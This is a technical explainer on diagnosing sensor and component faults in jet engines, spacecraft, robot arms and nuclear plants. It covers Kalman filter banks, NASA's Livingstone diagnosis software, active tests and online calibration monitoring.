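| WSSR of the seven sensor filters | Eighth filter: WSSR and WSST both low | Eighth filter: at least one high |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 1. No fault | 2. Fault detected, cause unknown |
| At least one high, at least two low | 3. Fault detected, cause unknown | 4. Fault detected, cause unknown |
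| All but one high | 5. Fault detected, cause unknown | 6. Fault in the sensor that the low filter ignores |
| All high | 7. Damaged component or actuator | 8. Large damage to a component or actuator |

An actuator here is a device that carries out the controller's commands, such as the fuel valve. In cases 6 and 7, only one explanation remains possible. In case 5, the cause could be either a sensor fault or damage, so the monitor reports a fault without giving a cause. Case 7 does not show which part is damaged, and Kobayashi and Simon suggest a further set of filters to identify it.

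Case 8 is different because the monitor has rejected every explanation. Kobayashi and Simon interpret this result as damage too large for the tuning parameters to absorb within the WSST limit. Their interpretation depends on the assumptions that only one sensor can fail at a time and that several components and actuators can fail together, but never at the same time as a sensor.

If two sensors failed together, each of the first seven filters would use at least one false reading and the eighth would use both. All eight could then cross their thresholds, and the monitor would report a badly damaged engine. Ice blocking two probes could cause this, so the filter bank still has the common-cause problem that limits voting. A bird strike that damages the fan and breaks a probe also falls outside the assumptions.

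### What the simulation found

Kobayashi and Simon tested the monitor at one cruise condition with the power lever at 50, 60 and 68 degrees, on a scale from 38 to 72. They gave each sensor a constant error and looked for the smallest error that the monitor attributed to that sensor. The values below are percentages of the normal reading at maximum power.

| Sensor | Noise (one standard deviation) | Lever at 50° | Lever at 60° | Lever at 68° |
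|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Core speed | 0.25 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Compressor inlet pressure | 0.50 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Compressor inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Combustor inlet pressure | 0.50 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Combustor inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Low-pressure turbine inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The differences are larger when the errors are measured in standard deviations of the noise instead of percentages. The monitor isolated an error of less than three standard deviations in compressor inlet temperature, but at the lowest setting an error in core speed had to reach almost 19. In most tests the eighth filter was the last to cross its threshold, so the smallest error the monitor can isolate depends heavily on the tuning parameters, which the designers picked by trial and error.

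Lower thresholds would catch smaller errors, but there was little room to lower them. With no fault present, Kobayashi and Simon raised the sensor noise until any signal crossed its threshold, which happened at about 9% to 13% above the assumed noise level. They also shifted all ten health parameters together, so that the filters' model no longer matched the engine. The monitor tolerated a shift of 0.7% at the lowest power setting but only 0.3% at the highest, so it depends on regular updates of the reference health as the engine ages.

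The test for misclassification gave the best result. Kobayashi and Simon simulated 1,000 faults at each of three power settings, 850 of them component damage and 150 actuator errors. The damage reduced the performance of one to three components by 0.5% to 4%, although turbine flow capacity could rise or fall. The monitor classified none of the 3,000 faults as sensor faults. Without the eighth filter, it misclassified 97 as sensor faults at the lowest setting, 113 at the middle one and 108 at the highest, about 11% of all cases.

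The zero covers only cases where the monitor misclassified fan damage as a sensor fault. A monitor that missed the damage entirely would also score zero.

The monitor did make the opposite mistake, reporting damage when a sensor was at fault. A false core-speed reading changes the controller's commands to the adjustable vanes and the fuel valve, and the filters' linear model is accurate only near normal commands. When the commands move too far from normal, even the filter that ignores the core-speed sensor fits poorly, and its WSSR rises. The eighth filter can absorb changes in many readings at once, so its signals stay low. This combination is case 7, so the monitor reports a damaged component or actuator.

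Kobayashi and Simon had already fixed one version of this problem by letting two of the filters estimate an offset in the vane position. With the lever above 68 degrees, the fuel command also moved too far for the model, and the monitor again misclassified a core-speed sensor error as damage. The same thing happened at 68 degrees when they shifted all ten health parameters by 0.3%. They thought a similar correction for fuel flow might help but did not try it. The monitor never attributed an error in one sensor to a different sensor.

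The tests used a simulated engine, and the filters' linear models came from that same simulation. A real engine would differ from its model in ways the designers had not anticipated. The tests also covered only constant errors in steady cruise. Large throttle movements would cause false alarms because the estimates lag behind the readings. To address this, Kobayashi and Simon proposed thresholds that change with engine conditions.

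### A model beside two sensors

Many engine computers already receive two measurements of each quantity, through channels A and B. If the two disagree, both may still pass the range and rate checks, and the computer can't tell which is wrong, as described earlier. *Aircraft Engine On-Line Diagnostics Through Dual-Channel Sensor Measurements* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2008) uses an onboard engine model as a third channel to identify the faulty one.

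Their system compares A with B, compares each with the model, and uses a Kalman filter on each channel to detect smaller deviations. It also computes a component fault signal for each channel:

CFS = Σ (rᵢ/τᵢ)² − max (rᵢ/τᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the difference between sensor i's reading and the model's prediction, measured in standard deviations of noise, and τᵢ is the threshold for that difference. The formula adds (rᵢ/τᵢ)² for all seven sensors and then removes the largest term, so a single bad sensor cannot raise the signal. Damage usually moves several readings. If four of the differences reach 80% of their thresholds and the other three stay at zero, the sum is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. Removing the largest term leaves 1.92, which is above the study's limit of 1.2 even though no difference has crossed its threshold.

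The system then applies these rules:

- If A and B disagree by more than two standard deviations, the sensor is faulty. Comparison with the model and the Kalman filters may show which channel is to blame.
- If A and B agree for every sensor and the component fault signal is above its limit, a component is damaged.
- If A and B agree and only some other residual is too large, the system reports an anomaly without naming a cause.

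Agreement between two channels is good evidence that a sensor is working, and checking for it doesn't require the model. This check fails if a common cause pushes both channels the same way. Even then, a large difference between the readings and the model's prediction can trigger an anomaly report, whereas a voting scheme would accept the readings because they agree.

A signal had to stay above its threshold for half a second before the system responded. In simulated cruise, the system detected an error of 1.8 standard deviations in any of the seven sensors. It also identified the faulty channel at that size for five of them, but the error had to be as large as 2.4 standard deviations for fan speed and 3.2 for core speed. An error of 3.2 standard deviations in core speed is about 0.8%, compared with 3.4% to 4.7% in the 2004 study, which had no second channel.

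Damage was harder to detect. Kobayashi and Simon simulated 3,600 cases, which covered nine combinations of damaged components at four levels of severity, from 1–2% to 4–5%. They compared three versions of the system:

| Version | Damage identified | Anomaly only | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older linear model, no Kalman filter | 69.3% | 2.9% | 27.8% |
| Nonlinear model, no Kalman filter | 65.9% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
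| Nonlinear model with Kalman filter | 65.9% | 11.7% | 22.4% |

The more accurate nonlinear model identified less damage than the linear one. When a part breaks, the relations between the engine's measurements change, and the nonlinear model follows some of that change through the altered control commands. The linear model does not follow it, so its error adds to the residuals and makes the damage more visible. Adding the Kalman filter reduced missed cases, but only by reporting more anomalies of unknown cause.

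More than 80% of the misses involved damage to the fan, the booster (a small compressor behind it) or both. When the fan alone was 3–4% below normal, the system missed 92 of 100 cases. It detected every case of damage to the high-pressure turbine, even at the mildest level. Kobayashi and Simon attribute the difference to the sensors, which barely respond to fan damage. A better algorithm cannot recover information that the sensors do not provide. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) similarly reports that a search of sensor combinations at cruise found none that worked for some components.

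These tests used the same engine model to simulate the real engine and to serve as the onboard model. Kobayashi and Simon allowed for differences between the two when they set the thresholds, but the two matched exactly in the sensor and damage tests.

### Observers that learn

The 2004 monitor assumes that a sensor never fails at the same time as a component or an actuator. In *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for actuators. They diagnose simultaneous sensor and actuator faults with an observer, a model that runs during operation and uses sensor readings to correct its estimates, as a Kalman filter does. Two neural networks supply the observer with fault estimates, one for actuators and one for sensors. The networks are trained on fault data beforehand, and their last layers keep adjusting during operation.

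The paper first works out when faults can be separated. Each fault pushes the measurements in some direction, which Taheri and colleagues call its signature. A fault can be isolated only if no combination of the other faults could produce its signature. They express this condition as an angle that must be greater than zero.

In the invented engine, dividing the shifts in temperature, fuel flow and core speed by noise levels of 10 °C, 0.5% and 0.25% gives turbine and compressor signatures about 86 degrees apart. Without core speed, the angle between them shrinks to about one degree. That angle still satisfies the mathematical condition, but noise would make the two faults indistinguishable in practice.

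Taheri and colleagues get more fault directions by considering how measurements change over time. A weak reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, first changes the craft's acceleration, while a sensor error changes the reading immediately. The angle between fault directions can vary as the machine moves, so it may be possible to tell a fault apart from others at one moment but not at another.

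The learning rule can use these angles. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the networks in whatever way reduces the residual fastest, even if that means attributing a fault to a healthy sensor. The paper instead uses mirror descent, which lets designers set smaller steps for faults that are hard to separate. The paper's version also discourages estimates that spread the residual over many faults at once.

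Taheri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with four reaction wheels. One wheel dropped to 25% effectiveness and another to 50%, for overlapping periods. At the same time, the roll and pitch sensors developed oscillating errors of up to about two degrees, while the yaw sensor stayed healthy. Mirror descent tracked the two sensor errors more closely than gradient descent did, and its estimate of the yaw sensor's error stayed near zero. Gradient descent's estimate for the yaw sensor drifted away from zero, falsely indicating a fault.

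The result shows that simultaneous sensor and actuator faults can be separated, but it comes from a single simulated scenario and includes no rates of false alarms or missed detections. The accompanying proof guarantees that the errors remain bounded, but not that they are small enough to identify the right part.

Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, tested learned residuals on data from a real turbocharged petrol engine. The faults were a physical leak in the intake manifold and errors in two pressure sensors and an airflow sensor, simulated by scaling the sensors' readings. Each residual came from a neural network that followed the structure of the physical equations for part of the engine and was trained only on fault-free data. The residual should therefore respond to some faults and not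 to others.

The method runs several networks for each residual and measures how far their predictions differ. A large difference suggests conditions unlike the training data, so the monitor discards the residual as unreliable. Otherwise, it raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold that widens when the predictions are noisy. If the residual stays below the threshold, the monitor records "no conclusion", because a small residual does not prove that the engine is healthy.

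On the petrol engine, these two measures together reduced the average false alarm rate from 4.8% to 0.4%, where a false alarm is a residual responding to a fault it should have ignored or when there was no fault. The average rate at which residuals missed faults they should have detected rose from 54% to 67%. A real fault also creates conditions unlike the training data, so the monitor can discard evidence of damage along with false alarms.

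Neural networks can also break the expected pattern of residuals, because they learn which signals usually move together, whether or not one physically causes the other. In a simulated system of two water tanks, one residual kept responding to a blockage that should not have affected it. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to a network that had learned a correlation instead of the true dynamics. The pattern of residuals then points to the wrong part, even though each network predicts normal operation well.

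A third approach uses relations among sensors learned from healthy data instead of physical equations. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, warn that the sensor with the largest residual may be healthy, since a faulty reading also spoils the predictions for other sensors. Their method replaces each suspect reading with an estimate and checks whether this improves the prediction of another sensor's reading. They tested it by adding artificial sensor faults to 217 operating points measured on a 12-litre diesel engine.

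The system issued a diagnosis for 77.3% of the faulty groups of measurements, and 92.1% of those diagnoses were correct about both the sensor and the type of fault. Choosing the sensor with the largest adjusted error did about as well, with 78.0% and 91.8%. The system also diagnosed a fault in 6.7% of healthy groups. At these rates, if 1% of groups were faulty, about nine out of ten diagnoses would be false. All the false diagnoses came from one set of engine speeds missing from the training data, so the rate could be much lower or higher on another engine.

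The diesel data contained no damaged engines, so the test could not show whether the method would mistake damage for a sensor fault. Dahiya and Gupta caution that physical changes in the engine can also raise an alarm, so an alarm does not confirm that a sensor has failed. Testing for that mistake requires data in which both the engine and its sensors change. *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*, by Bolemant and Noethen, provides a synthetic dataset of this kind, with sensor faults added to jet engines that wear and fly under varying conditions.

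## Working out which part failed by logic and by test

Numerical residuals suit quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature and pressure. But many parts of a machine have only a few possible states, such as a switch that is on or off, or a valve that is open, closed or stuck. A monitor can diagnose these parts by logic. It checks the possible combinations of states, including failed ones, and rejects any that contradict the commands sent or the readings received. Engineers call this consistency-based diagnosis.

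### Modes and likelihoods

A part's possible states are called its modes. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the modes that NASA engineers defined for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998. A power switch had seven, including on, off, stuck on and stuck off. The sensor that reported the switch's position had four: working, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. Because the sensor has failure modes of its own, the monitor can treat a bad sensor and a bad switch as rival explanations of the same reading. The unknown mode is consistent with any reading, so it covers failures that nobody foresaw.

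The models are deliberately coarse. Separate software sorts each measurement into a category such as low, normal or high, and engineers distinguish two failures only if they require different responses. For example, a switch may be stuck because its driver circuit failed or because too much current welded it shut, but engineers model both as a single failure mode if the remedy is the same.

Each failure mode also has a prior likelihood, an estimate of how often it occurs. If the parts fail independently, the probability of a combination of modes is proportional to

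P(m₁) × P(m₂) × … × P(mₙ) × C

where P(mᵢ) is the prior likelihood of part i's mode. C is 1 if the combination agrees with the commands and readings, and 0 if it contradicts them.

Each of Deep Space 1's 12 switches had seven modes, and each switch's position sensor had four, which gives 28¹², or about 230 quadrillion, combinations. The spacecraft's diagnosis program, Livingstone, could not check them all. When it found a contradiction, it worked out which assumptions could not all be true and changed only those, trying likely failures before unlikely ones.

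### A switch that seems to be off

Suppose a monitor commands a switch to turn on. The switch's status sensor reads off, but a current sensor downstream measures a normal current. Assume, with invented numbers, that the switch and its status sensor each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck off. The current sensor has the same chance of failing, and may then give any reading.

| Switch | Status sensor | Current sensor | Consistent with the readings? | Prior likelihood |
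|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Working | Working | No, the status sensor would read on | – |
| Stuck off | Working | Working | No, there would be no current | – |
| On | Stuck off | Working | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| On | Stuck off | Failed | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stuck off | Working | Failed | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stuck off | Stuck off | Failed | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the switch is on and its status sensor is faulty. If the current were zero, the diagnosis would be a stuck switch, because that one fault would explain both readings, while a faulty status sensor would need a second fault to explain the missing current. Without a current sensor, a stuck switch and a faulty status sensor would be equally likely.

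As with voting, common-cause failures make the result less certain. If one in ten switch failures came from an electrical surge that also damaged the current sensor, the two would fail together in about one in 10,000 cases instead of one in a million. The odds in favour of a bad status sensor would drop to about 10 to 1.

The current reading may also be less informative than the example suggests. Deep Space 1's model had 12 switches but only three current sensors. When one sensor measures the combined current to several devices, a normal reading is weaker evidence that any particular switch is on.

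### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an artificial intelligence system called Remote Agent operate parts of Deep Space 1. It consisted of three programs. A planner turned goals, such as an hour of navigation work each day, into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks down into commands, and Livingstone diagnosed failures and proposed repairs. They worked together as follows:

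1. The executive sent a command. Livingstone received a copy and predicted the readings that should follow.
2. If the actual readings differed, Livingstone searched for the likeliest set of modes that could explain them.
3. The executive requested a repair, and Livingstone looked for the cheapest one, such as repeating the command, resetting a device or switching to a backup.
4. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that did not need the failed part.

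A new plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, so Remote Agent used the last step only when it had no other way to continue.

The Remote Agent team could not count on a real failure during the experiment, so they simulated four by feeding false readings to the software. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes how the software responded. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on, and after repeated attempts to switch it off, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera used. On 21 May an electronics unit appeared to fail, and the software reactivated it. Then a sensor appeared to fail, and the software correctly attributed the fault to the sensor rather than to the device it measured. Finally, a thruster appeared to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

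The simulations showed that Livingstone could reason correctly on a spacecraft's computer and that the executive could act on its diagnoses. But the team had chosen readings that matched each failure, and a real failure might produce readings that no one had modelled.

Remote Agent also had a real failure in its own software. On the morning of 18 May, it did not switch off the ion engine as planned. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues traced the fault to the executive, where two parallel processes were each waiting for a signal from the other. The fault depended on a coincidence of timing that had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The team stopped the experiment after it had met about 70% of its objectives.

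In about ten hours, the engineers designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. They also wrote a software fix, but the mission's managers thought it had not been tested enough and decided to run the new scenario without it. The second run met all the remaining objectives.

Livingstone had not caused the stoppage, but the second run exposed a weakness that affected diagnosis. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of that state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Bernard and colleagues write that resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented it.

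### Keeping several explanations open

According to *Automated Diagnosis and Control of Complex Systems* (2007), the version of Livingstone on Deep Space 1 tracked only one hypothesis. Its successor, Livingstone 2, tracks several, which matters when later readings contradict the explanation that looked best at first.

In 2004, NASA installed Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One, a satellite already in orbit. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes a test involving the cover of one of the satellite's cameras. One sensor reported whether the cover was fully open and another whether it was fully closed. The engineers simulated a failure of the "open" sensor, making it keep reading "not fully open" after a command to open the cover. Livingstone 2 listed two explanations, a failed sensor and a cover stuck partway. Later in the sequence, the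 satellite commanded the cover to close, and the other sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so only the sensor fault remained. A monitor that had kept only the stuck-cover explanation would have had to conclude that the cover had freed itself.

Livingstone 2 ranks explanations using whole numbers as rough substitutes for probabilities. Less likely failures have higher ranks. For an explanation with several failures, the program adds the ranks, which has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. When the cover appeared to be stuck closed, for example, a jammed cover had a rank of 1 and the failure of both sensors had a rank of 2.

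Keeping several explanations helps only if new evidence arrives. In another test, the sensor on the cover mechanism's power supply still read "enabled" after a command to disable the supply. Either the supply or the sensor could have failed, and nothing later in the test showed which. The list of explanations may also be incomplete. The satellite's slow processor limited the search, and in one scenario Livingstone 2 listed one two-fault explanation on the ground and a different, equally likely one in orbit.

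A part needs time to respond to a command, so Livingstone 2 puts a moving part into a temporary mode, such as "opening", in which any reading is acceptable. It starts checking readings again when a timer runs out. On Earth Observing One, the delays ranged from 8 to 40 seconds, partly because the processor was often slow to pass on readings.

Hayden and colleagues use the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate the danger of brief false signals. Investigators believe that the lander's software treated a momentary signal from a touchdown sensor as a landing and shut down the descent engine too early. Hayden and colleagues argue that a model linking touchdown to altitude would have detected a contradiction and probably diagnosed a sensor failure. The argument benefits from hindsight, since the engineers had written a requirement to ignore the sensor above 40 metres, but the software's specifications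 omitted it.

Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, report that 16 of 17 test scenarios succeeded. In the other, a data gate failed to open when commanded. The satellite then commanded it to close before the first reading arrived, so the final reading correctly showed it closed and Livingstone 2 missed the failure.

The program also monitored the satellite for at least 143 days, at an average of about 15 imaging sequences a day. It raised two false alarms, both because information about commands was missing or late. In one case, an overloaded processor reported that a motor had power before it reported the command to turn that power on, so the motor seemed to have switched on without a command. None of the parts that Livingstone 2 monitored failed during this time, so this run did not test how well the program diagnoses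 real failures.

### Which faults a robot arm can tell apart

The power supply and its sensor on Earth Observing One formed an ambiguity group. Engineers can often find such groups before a machine starts work, by analysing how its sensors connect to its other parts. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) did this for a seven-jointed robot arm on a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory testbed for missions to icy moons. They used MONSID, a diagnosis program that models the arm's healthy behaviour and looks for the source of any inconsistency.

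MONSID passes data through its model in both directions. Going forwards, it calculates each joint's angle from the command, then the position of the end of the arm from all seven angles. Going backwards, it calculates the angles by adding up the measured joint velocities over time, because a seven-jointed arm can reach the same position in many ways and the position alone does not determine the angles.

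This gives three values for the angle of each joint: one from the command, one from the velocities and one from the encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's position. A camera separately measures where the end of the arm is. The table uses invented readings to show what different disagreements would mean for a joint commanded to 40°.

| Angle from command | Angle from encoder | Angle from velocities | Position of arm's end | Possible fault |
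|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 45° | 40° | As expected at 40° | Encoder |
| 40° | 45° | 45° | As expected at 45° | Actuator or its command |
| 40° | 40° | 40° | Not as expected | Bent arm or camera |

MONSID can isolate an encoder fault because other information gives the joint's angle independently, provided the velocity measurement does not come from the same encoder. An actuator and its command form an ambiguity group because no sensor sits between them, so if the joint moves to the wrong angle, either could be at fault. A sensor that recorded the command as it reached the motor could distinguish the two cases.

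A bent arm and a faulty camera form another group, because the camera is the only sensor that measures the position of the arm's end. If engineers trust the camera, they can examine its images to find which section is bent. A second camera would provide an independent check.

Touma and colleagues had to work with the sensors already on the arm. They point out that extra sensors can break up ambiguity groups if engineers plan for diagnosis during design. A second encoder would add little here, because MONSID can already isolate encoder faults. A sensor placed where two possible faults have different effects would be more useful.

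Touma and colleagues tested MONSID by adding simulated biases to several encoders. In the example they show, it detected the bias and traced it to the right encoder, the one on joint 6 in the wrist. They say their tests confirmed that MONSID can distinguish actuator faults from encoder faults. But they simulated only encoder faults, so the tests did not show whether MONSID would attribute an actuator fault to the actuator or to its encoder.

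### Testing one explanation against another

When two explanations predict the same readings, the monitor can run an active test, which means issuing a command for which they predict different results. Watching for longer will not separate the explanations.

Consider the switch again, this time without the current sensor. The switch and its status sensor are equally likely to be stuck off. Commanding the switch off would be useless, because the status sensor would read off in both cases. It would be better to request a reply from the device that the switch powers. Suppose the device replies 99% of the time when it has power and never without it. A reply would prove that the switch is on and the status sensor is wrong. If there is no reply, the probability that the switch is stuck rises from 50% to

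0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 99%

Repeating a command or resetting a unit can distinguish a temporary failure from a permanent one. Deep Space 1's model had separate modes for communication failures that a reset would clear and for those that required switching the power off and on. If a reset worked, it both repaired the unit and confirmed the diagnosis. However, it would not explain why the unit had failed, and a reset can erase data that engineers need to find the cause.

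Another test is to swap channels. If exhaust thermometer A reads 30 degrees higher than thermometer B, a mechanic can swap their connections to the engine computer. If the high reading stays on the same channel, that channel is faulty. If it moves with thermometer A, the channel is fine, but either the thermometer is bad or the gas around it really is hotter. The mechanic can then swap the positions of the two thermometers. The sensor is probably bad if the high reading stays with thermometer A, and the gas is probably hotter if the high reading stays in the same place.

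Satellite operators on the ground often have to run tests like these. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019) describes how operators look for an unknown fault by switching off one piece of equipment after another. The researchers developed a program that plans such tests automatically and tried it on a physical test system built by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space.

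Their example is a data network that connects up to six instruments to a satellite's memory. A faulty instrument sends so much data that it blocks the network. The main computer asks every instrument for its status once a second, but some or all of the healthy ones may also fail to reply, so a missing reply does not identify the faulty one. The planned test switches off the instruments' network ports one by one until the others start replying again. The last port switched off belongs to the faulty instrument.

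With six instruments and one fault, this takes at most five steps. Switching off half the suspect instruments at a time would take at most three, but would interrupt more healthy instruments at the start. The best order depends on how disruptive each interruption is, and Chanthery and colleagues include the cost of actions in their planning.

Some tests require a machine to move. Touma and colleagues describe a planner that chooses a spacecraft's movements to distinguish actuator faults from sensor faults while keeping the risk of a collision below a set limit. On a spacecraft simulator, it isolated faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably than simpler methods. With a learned perception system, the monitor can instead replay stored inputs whose correct outputs are known.

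### When the test is unsafe

A test should be acceptable under every explanation still possible, not just the most likely one. Suppose a camera cover on Earth Observing One appears not to have closed. Opening and closing it again could help show whether the cover or its sensor is at fault. But if the satellite is turning towards the sun, an open cover exposes the camera to damage. Hayden and colleagues note that the same turn is allowed with the covers open when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, so the test could wait until then.

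A test may also disturb parts that are working. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled both the direction of the engine nozzle and the angle of the solar panels. Resetting the board could fix a communication problem with the engine, but it would also temporarily interrupt control of the panels. Even switching a device off may be risky. The mission's managers did not want Remote Agent to turn off the camera because they worried about the effect on its temperature. To keep the camera on, the team left the simulated "stuck on" failure active throughout the two-day scenario.

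Chanthery and colleagues set conditions for testing a satellite in operation. The test must not take resources the satellite needs, change its operating mode or interfere with a repair in progress. It must also finish before the satellite has to respond to the fault. A fault in a scientific instrument often leaves enough time for this. If the satellite has to respond at once, the tests must wait until it is safe.

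### When no test can decide

Sometimes no safe test can separate the remaining explanations. The monitor should then report all of them (the ambiguity group), with the likelihood of each and the readings that support it. It should also report which test would separate them and why that test is unavailable. If the monitor reports only the most likely explanation, people may treat it as a confirmed diagnosis.

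A diagnostic system should also report the consequences of each explanation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a temperature sensor has failed and a 10% chance that a heater is stuck on and could destroy a battery. Treating the sensor as faulty would probably be right, but a mistake could end the mission. Livingstone 2 reported how likely each explanation was and when the failure occurred, but not how serious the failure was or how soon it would become dangerous. Hayden and colleagues list this among its weaknesses.

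Ambiguity about which part failed does not matter if one response suits every explanation. In the thruster test on Deep Space 1, Livingstone determined that one of two valves was stuck closed but could not identify which one. It recommended a control mode that would solve the problem in either case.

Without such a response, satellites usually take the most cautious option. Chanthery and colleagues explain that a satellite enters safe mode when its attitude and orbit control sensors contradict one another and the cause is unclear. When it can detect a fault but not trace it to a particular unit, the whole spacecraft is often out of service for several hours to several days.

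## Slow sensor drift and slow wear

Active tests and safe modes start after an event, such as a failed command or two sensors that disagree. Gradual change may never cause such an event. If a thermometer's error grows by 0.1 °C per flight, or turbine wear raises the true temperature at that rate, every reading passes the range and rate checks, and noise hides the change between flights. Comparing today's readings with last year's would reveal the trend, but a healthy machine's readings should also change over a year of normal ageing.

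*Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery holds less charge and its depth sensors have drifted, but its software still plans missions as if both were new. They call the result "agnostic collapse", in which performance drops below an acceptable level although no single part has failed and no diagnostic has raised an alarm. The paper is a proposal and gives no figures from its simulations, but its example shows the difficulty that sensors and machine age together.

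### A reference that moves with the engine

Kobayashi and Simon's filter bank depends on regular updates of the reference health h₀. Every few flights, software on the ground estimates all the health parameters from recorded trends. Engineers then set h₀ to the new estimate and rebuild the engine model and the Kalman filters around it. If a full rebuild is impractical, they at least update the expected steady readings, while keeping the old equations for how the engine responds to changes.

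After each update, the residuals no longer include the wear that has built up so far, so the thresholds can stay tight without causing false alarms as the system ages. Sudden damage stands out as a jump from the latest reference.

The ground software can mistake sensor drift for engine wear because it monitors the engine through the same sensors. Suppose the exhaust thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1 °C per flight and the software updates the reference every 50 flights. The residual climbs to 5 °C, returns to zero with each update and climbs again. After 300 flights the thermometer reads 30 °C high, but the residual has never exceeded half the noise in a single reading. If the software attributes the whole trend to the turbine, the model will include a 3% loss of turbine efficiency even though the real turbine has not degraded.

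Fuel flow could expose the mistake, since a turbine that had really lost 3% would burn 2.4% more fuel. But the discrepancy at each update is only 0.4%, which is smaller than the noise in one fuel reading. Averaging over 50 flights would reveal it if the software checked for it. However, with ten health parameters and only seven sensors, the software could also remove the discrepancy by slightly adjusting other parameters.

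Updating can also hide real wear. A turbine that loses 0.5% between updates never produces a large residual, however worn it becomes. The monitor therefore also needs to track the total change since the engine was new or overhauled, and compare it with a separate limit. That total includes any sensor drift absorbed by earlier updates, so a large total isn't enough to identify what changed. It also makes sense to postpone an update while a sensor is suspect.

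### Predicting each sensor from the others

Nuclear plants have this problem with the transmitters that measure pressure, level and flow, some of which can trigger a reactor shutdown. Plants traditionally calibrate these transmitters by hand at regular intervals. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes how technicians isolate an instrument, sometimes remove it, and apply a series of known inputs.

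Fewer than 5% of the instruments that technicians calibrate need any correction, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006), the first volume of a three-volume study of alternatives that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned from the University of Tennessee. Calibration can also damage good instruments or leave them wrongly adjusted. Meanwhile, a transmitter that starts to drift soon after an outage may give wrong readings until the next one.

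Online calibration monitoring checks the transmitters while the plant runs. One common method, autoassociative kernel regression, stores snapshots of all the sensors from a period when they were healthy. "Autoassociative" means that the model predicts the same sensors that it takes as inputs. For each new set of readings, it measures the distance dᵢ to every stored snapshot yᵢ and computes

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²)

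ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The prediction ŷ is a weighted average of stored snapshots, with more weight given to those most like the present. The constant s controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The multivariate state estimation technique also combines stored snapshots, but it corrects the weights for how similar the snapshots are to one another. Several US plants have tried this technique under licence from Argonne National Laboratory.

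Feedwater flow, steam flow and turbine pressure all rise and fall with reactor power. In this invented example, the readings are scaled so that all three sensors show the same number in a healthy plant, and s is 1. The memory holds four snapshots, one each with all three sensors at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plant is now at 1, but the feedwater sensor has drifted to 2, so the readings are 2, 1 and 1.

| Stored snapshot | Squared distance | Weight |
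|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is 1.33 for every sensor. The feedwater residual is therefore 0.67, although the sensor is off by 1, and the two healthy sensors have residuals of −0.33. In what engineers call spillover, a drifting input shifts the predictions in the same direction, which hides part of the drift and makes healthy sensors look faulty.

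Leaving each sensor out of its own prediction solves half of the problem. The model then predicts a feedwater flow of 1.02 from the two healthy sensors, so the residual shows almost the entire error. But it predicts a steam flow of 1.5 from turbine pressure and the bad feedwater reading, and the false residuals on the healthy sensors grow from −0.33 to −0.5.

When several sensors measure the same quantity, their average can serve as the prediction, but spillover affects it too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, developed a program that reduces the effect by weighting each sensor according to how many of the others it agrees with. This helps only once a sensor has drifted far enough to disagree with others. If three thermometers read 630, 602 and 598 and the tolerance is 15 degrees, the first gets zero weight and the estimate is 600. If the first has drifted only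 to 612, it still agrees with both of the others and gets full weight, which raises the estimate to 604 and leaves a residual of 8 degrees instead of 12.

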